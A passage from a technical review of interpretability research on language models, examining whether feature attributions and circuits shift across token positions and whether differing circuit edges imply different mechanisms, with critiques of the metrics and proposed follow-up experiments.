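The implied reference for every feature is an activation of zero at every step, so a moving reference vector doesn't explain the changes. The activations at prompt positions are also fixed, so an attribution to a prompt feature can change only through the gradient. But the target changes at each step, and in the last of the analyses, so does the number of eligible features.

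As in the earlier example of a plain sum, counting tokens is enough to reproduce the reported figures for the crossover. Suppose the prompt has 25 tokens and every prompt and history token receives the same amount of attribution. After 25 generated tokens, the prompt and the history each have half of the total. After 30, the history has 30/55, or 55%.

Whether this happened depends on the length of the prompts. One question in the paper, "Who sang the song 'If god was one of us?'", has only about a dozen tokens, not counting any template tokens. With a 12-token prompt, equal shares per token would put the crossover after 12 generated tokens and give the history 71% after 30. A share of 55% would then mean that each prompt token still received about twice as much as each history token. With a longer prompt, the same split could reflect equal reliance on every token. Dividing each total by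 its number of tokens would distinguish these cases.

The limit of 512 features could also distort the split if the software keeps the strongest ones. Suppose the prompt has 1,000 features with an attribution of 1 each and the history has 256 features with 2 each. The history's true share is 512/1,512, or 34%. Keeping the top 512 features retains all 256 from the history but only 256 from the prompt, which raises the history's share to 67%. If the prompt had the stronger features, the limit would lower the history's share instead. Repeating the run with the main experiments' limit of 4,096 features would be a simple check.

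Summing absolute values can also overstate the history's net effect. Two history features with attributions of +5 and −5 add 10 to the history's total, although together they don't change the logit. A longer history can contain more such pairs, so its total can grow faster than its net effect.

Different targets could explain much of the fall in similarity. Neighbouring tokens often belong to the same name or phrase, while tokens 12 apart usually don't. A model that used the same heads throughout a list of names, as in the earlier example, would show a similar decline. The overlap may still be well above zero even when it is no higher than for random answers, because those answers respond to the same prompt and probably share many features.

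The L1 distance also has a weakness, because it can increase even when the pattern of attributions stays the same. If every attribution shrinks by half, the distance between the two sets is half the original total, unless the analyst rescales them first. The shrinking attributions could therefore account for some of the increase in distance. They can't explain the Jaccard result, because scaling all attributions equally doesn't change that measure.

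Averages at later positions may also cover a different set of answers from those at earlier positions. The main experiments stopped each answer at 20 tokens, while the token-level results continue to position 31. If many of the longer samples ended early, the late averages include only the answers that continued. Measuring the same long answers at every position would avoid this problem.

A real shift from prompt to history does not necessarily mean that the model has switched mechanisms. The method measures only direct effects on the logit, so it counts any influence of the prompt that passes through generated tokens towards the history. The same feature, such as one that represents the singer's name, might also act first at a prompt position and later at a position in the answer.

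### The steering check

Cho and colleagues tested their attributions by changing the features. For each answer, they averaged each feature's attribution over all the tokens, selected the 10 features with the largest averages, and compared them with 10 random features. At a steering strength of −1, features with positive attribution drop to zero and those with negative attribution double. A strength of +1 does the reverse.

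At −1, the average logit of the answer's tokens fell by 0.093, and at +1 it rose by 0.232. The random features had a less clear effect. If the attributions were exactly linear, the two changes would be equal and opposite, but the rise was about 2.5 times the fall. The attributions therefore predict the direction of the effect better than its size.

The selected features seem to influence the text, but we can't tell from an average over the answer whether early and late tokens depend on different features. The researchers also steered with features selected from the first token, the last token or the first five tokens, and found smaller average shifts in the same direction. If anything, this is mild evidence of continuity, because features selected at one end of an answer would have little average effect if they mattered only there.

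In another experiment, they steered individual steps of written reasoning. Qwen3-0.6B solved problems from two mathematics datasets in up to 12 steps. For an earlier step and a later one, the researchers changed the strength of five features and measured its correlation with the logits of a group of possible continuations at the later step. The correlations for features associated with the first two steps were:

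| Later step | From step 1 | Step pairs | From step 2 | Step pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.46 | 74 | 0.10 | 89 |
| 6 | 0.46 | 55 | 0.02 | 63 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 45 | 0.01 | 47 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 38 | 0.05 | 36 |
| 12 | 0.27 | 25 | −0.07 | 18 |

The first step kept a fairly consistent influence, while most other steps had almost none, including those just before the target. This doesn't fit the simple idea that the model gradually replaces early information with its most recent text. However, the correlation measures how consistently steering works, not how strongly. The later rows also come from fewer pairs, because not every solution has 12 steps, so a change in the mix of problems could cause some of the decline.

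Cho and colleagues leave a full tracing of token-level dynamics to future work. The most useful next experiment would be to give Qwen3-4B the same choice between two answers early and late in its generated text, and select the strongest features for each choice. Researchers would then replace each group's activations with those from a corrupted prompt and measure the effect on both choices. They should match features by layer and feature number but not by position, so that a feature that has moved from the prompt to the history doesn't count as new.

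The crossed pattern from the previous section, in which the early features affect only the early choice and the late features affect only the late one, would be good evidence of a switch. If each group affected both choices about equally, the shift from prompt to history would not involve different components. The run needs the same random controls as before.

### Circuits for different positions in a prompt

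Rai and colleagues tested whether a model uses the same circuit to find a fact wherever it appears. Each prompt lists eight objects in eight boxes ("The fan is in box E, the computer is in box H", and so on) and ends with "Box E contains the". In the P1 variant, the answer is the first object listed, and in P8 it is the last. For each position, the researchers found a circuit using 600 prompts and tested it on another 200. They kept the top 5% of edges, ranked by attribution patching with integrated gradients.

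In Qwen2.5-7B, circuits for neighbouring positions had a Jaccard overlap of 0.60 to 0.76. The overlap fell steadily with distance, to 0.41 between P1 and P8. Circuits also transferred less well to more distant positions. Faithfulness is 1 when a circuit matches the full model and 0 when it does no better than an empty circuit. The P1 circuit scored 0.93 on its own prompts but only 0.27 on P8 prompts.

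The reference is well matched because the corrupted prompt always keeps the list of objects and changes only the letter in the final question, to one that isn't in the list. The model answers accurately at the positions the paper reports (96% at P1, 98% at P4 and 99% at P7), so the later positions aren't too hard for it. Resampling the test prompts typically changed faithfulness by less than 0.1, and by at most 0.22 in the box task on this model, far less than the drop of 0.66.

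The circuits' edges connect components such as heads and MLPs, whatever the token position, so the object's new location does not by itself make the circuits different. A head that retrieved the first and last objects in the same way could appear in both circuits. But the attributions combine all positions, so the cancellation that Haklay and colleagues found could still change which edges rank highest.

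The failure to transfer is stronger evidence than the low overlap. Across all the tasks and models in the study, the median overlap was:

| Transfer between the two circuits | Median edge overlap |
|---|---|
| In both directions | 0.54 |
| In one direction | 0.55 |
| In neither direction | 0.45 |

Overlap does not distinguish two-way from one-way transfer. In Qwen, the P1 and P8 circuits overlap less than the typical pair for which transfer fails in both directions, but their transfer fails in only one, since the P8 circuit still explains the P1 prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, neither circuit explains the other's prompts, which makes the case for different mechanisms much stronger in that model.

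High faithfulness can also hide a difference in mechanisms. The researchers mixed addition problems with a two-box version of the task and found one circuit for the mixture in Llama. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Circuits found on each task alone scored only −0.17 and 0.12 on the other. The mixed circuit combined edges from both. Similarly, an analyst who averages attributions over all the steps of an answer could get one faithful circuit even if the model switched mechanisms halfway through.

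### Different circuits with the same function

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, argue that a difference in edges is often weak evidence about how a model works. In their task, the model sees five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the first five words again, and then has to repeat the target. The rule is always the same, but they draw the words from one of four frequency bands, ranging from rare to common in the training data, or from a mixture of all four.

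They used an automated search that removes edges one at a time if doing so barely changes the model's output. With five Pythia models, five sets of words and three separate samples of each set, they obtained 75 circuits. The repeated samples show how much the edges vary when the frequency band stays the same:

| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
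| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |

Changing the band lowers the overlap in every model, but only by 0.013 to 0.032. In Pythia-1.4B, most of the difference between two circuits would be there even if both came from the same band.

To test whether the remaining differences matter, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges shared by all five sets. They then added the edges found in only one band and measured how much accuracy improved on that band and on the others. If these edges raised accuracy by 50 percentage points on their own band and by an average of 45 on the others, the transfer efficiency would be 90%. An efficiency near zero would mean that the edges improve accuracy only on their own band. Transfer efficiency ranged from 81% in the smallest model to 97% in the largest, so edges found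 in only one band also helped on the others.

Edges shared by most of the sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Only 1% to 2% of the band-specific edges appeared in all three repeated searches. Swapping internal representations between bands also gave no sign of separate computations. The researchers suggest that the model has redundant routes and that small differences in the data determine which ones the search keeps.

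In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on the more common words, while circuits from the more common bands scored only 72% on the rarer words. The researchers attribute this gap to size, because the rare-word circuits are larger and contain most of the other circuits' edges. The edges also helped their own band more than the rest, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. This advantage disappeared with zero ablation, but that method reduced the larger models almost to chance, so any advantage would have been hard to detect. Mean ablation did less damage and also showed no significant advantage, which is more convincing given how much the choice of ablation can affect circuit scores.

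A control experiment makes the negative result more credible. The researchers trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these models, they first confirmed by ablation that the two rules relied on different components. The tests that had given the negative result then detected differences in both the edges and their function, so they can detect separate mechanisms when the difference is clear enough.

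Still, the study doesn't rule out changes with position. Its search makes one decision about each edge for all token positions, and the researchers say that specialisation by position is outside the study's scope. They also tested small models on simple tasks (copying and subject–verb agreement), so redundancy may matter less in other settings.

### Whether different edges imply different mechanisms

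Low overlap alone does not imply different mechanisms. Two searches within one frequency band in Pythia-1.4B overlapped less (0.385) than the circuits for P1 and P8 in Qwen (0.41). The search methods and models differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they show that low overlap is weak evidence of different mechanisms without repeated searches. The steady decline in overlap from neighbouring to distant positions is harder to attribute to noise.

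The studies differ in their transfer results. Circuits from different frequency bands mostly work on each other's prompts, and their extra edges help on prompts from every band. The P1 circuit from Rai and colleagues, however, lacks something required for P8 prompts. Circuit size doesn't explain this failure, because every circuit in that comparison has 5% of the model's edges. Qwen therefore probably uses partly different components for the two positions, although the evidence doesn't show two entirely separate mechanisms.

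Repeating the searches on the box prompts and running the test of adding edges to a shared core would both make this conclusion firmer. If the edges found only for P8 greatly improved faithfulness on P8 but hardly helped on P1, they would be specialised for P8. If they helped equally on both, the P1 circuit may just have missed some generally useful edges when the researchers cut the list at 5%.

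Part of the disagreement is about what counts as one mechanism. A model could find every object by matching the letter in the question to the letter in the list, but use different heads for early and late entries. This would count as a mechanism switch even though the procedure is the same, because a switch is defined by components and pathways. But the analyst must show that the model normally relies on different components, because a search can also return different edges when the same redundant routes are active in both cases.

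Both studies compare separate prompts and explain a single predicted token in each, so neither compares steps within one generation. Moving an object from P1 to P8 also changes its place in the list and its distance from the question. During generation, an object in the prompt keeps its place in the list, but its distance from the predicted token grows as the model adds text.

The box task could be adapted to test this. The analyst would keep the list and the final question the same but insert different amounts of the model's own text between them, with no mention of the boxes. At each length, the analyst would search for a circuit three times on new samples and test each one at the other lengths. Only the selected edges should stay active in these tests. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing edge of a selected component could raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85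 percentage points, which would hide a failure to transfer. The possible results are:

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Circuits overlap as much between lengths as between repeated searches | No sign that the edges depend on length |
| Overlap falls, but the circuits transfer in both directions | Different edges with the same function |
| The circuits transfer in one direction | One may contain the other, so compare them at equal size |
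| The circuits fail in both directions, and the extra edges help mainly at their own length | Good evidence of a mechanism switch |
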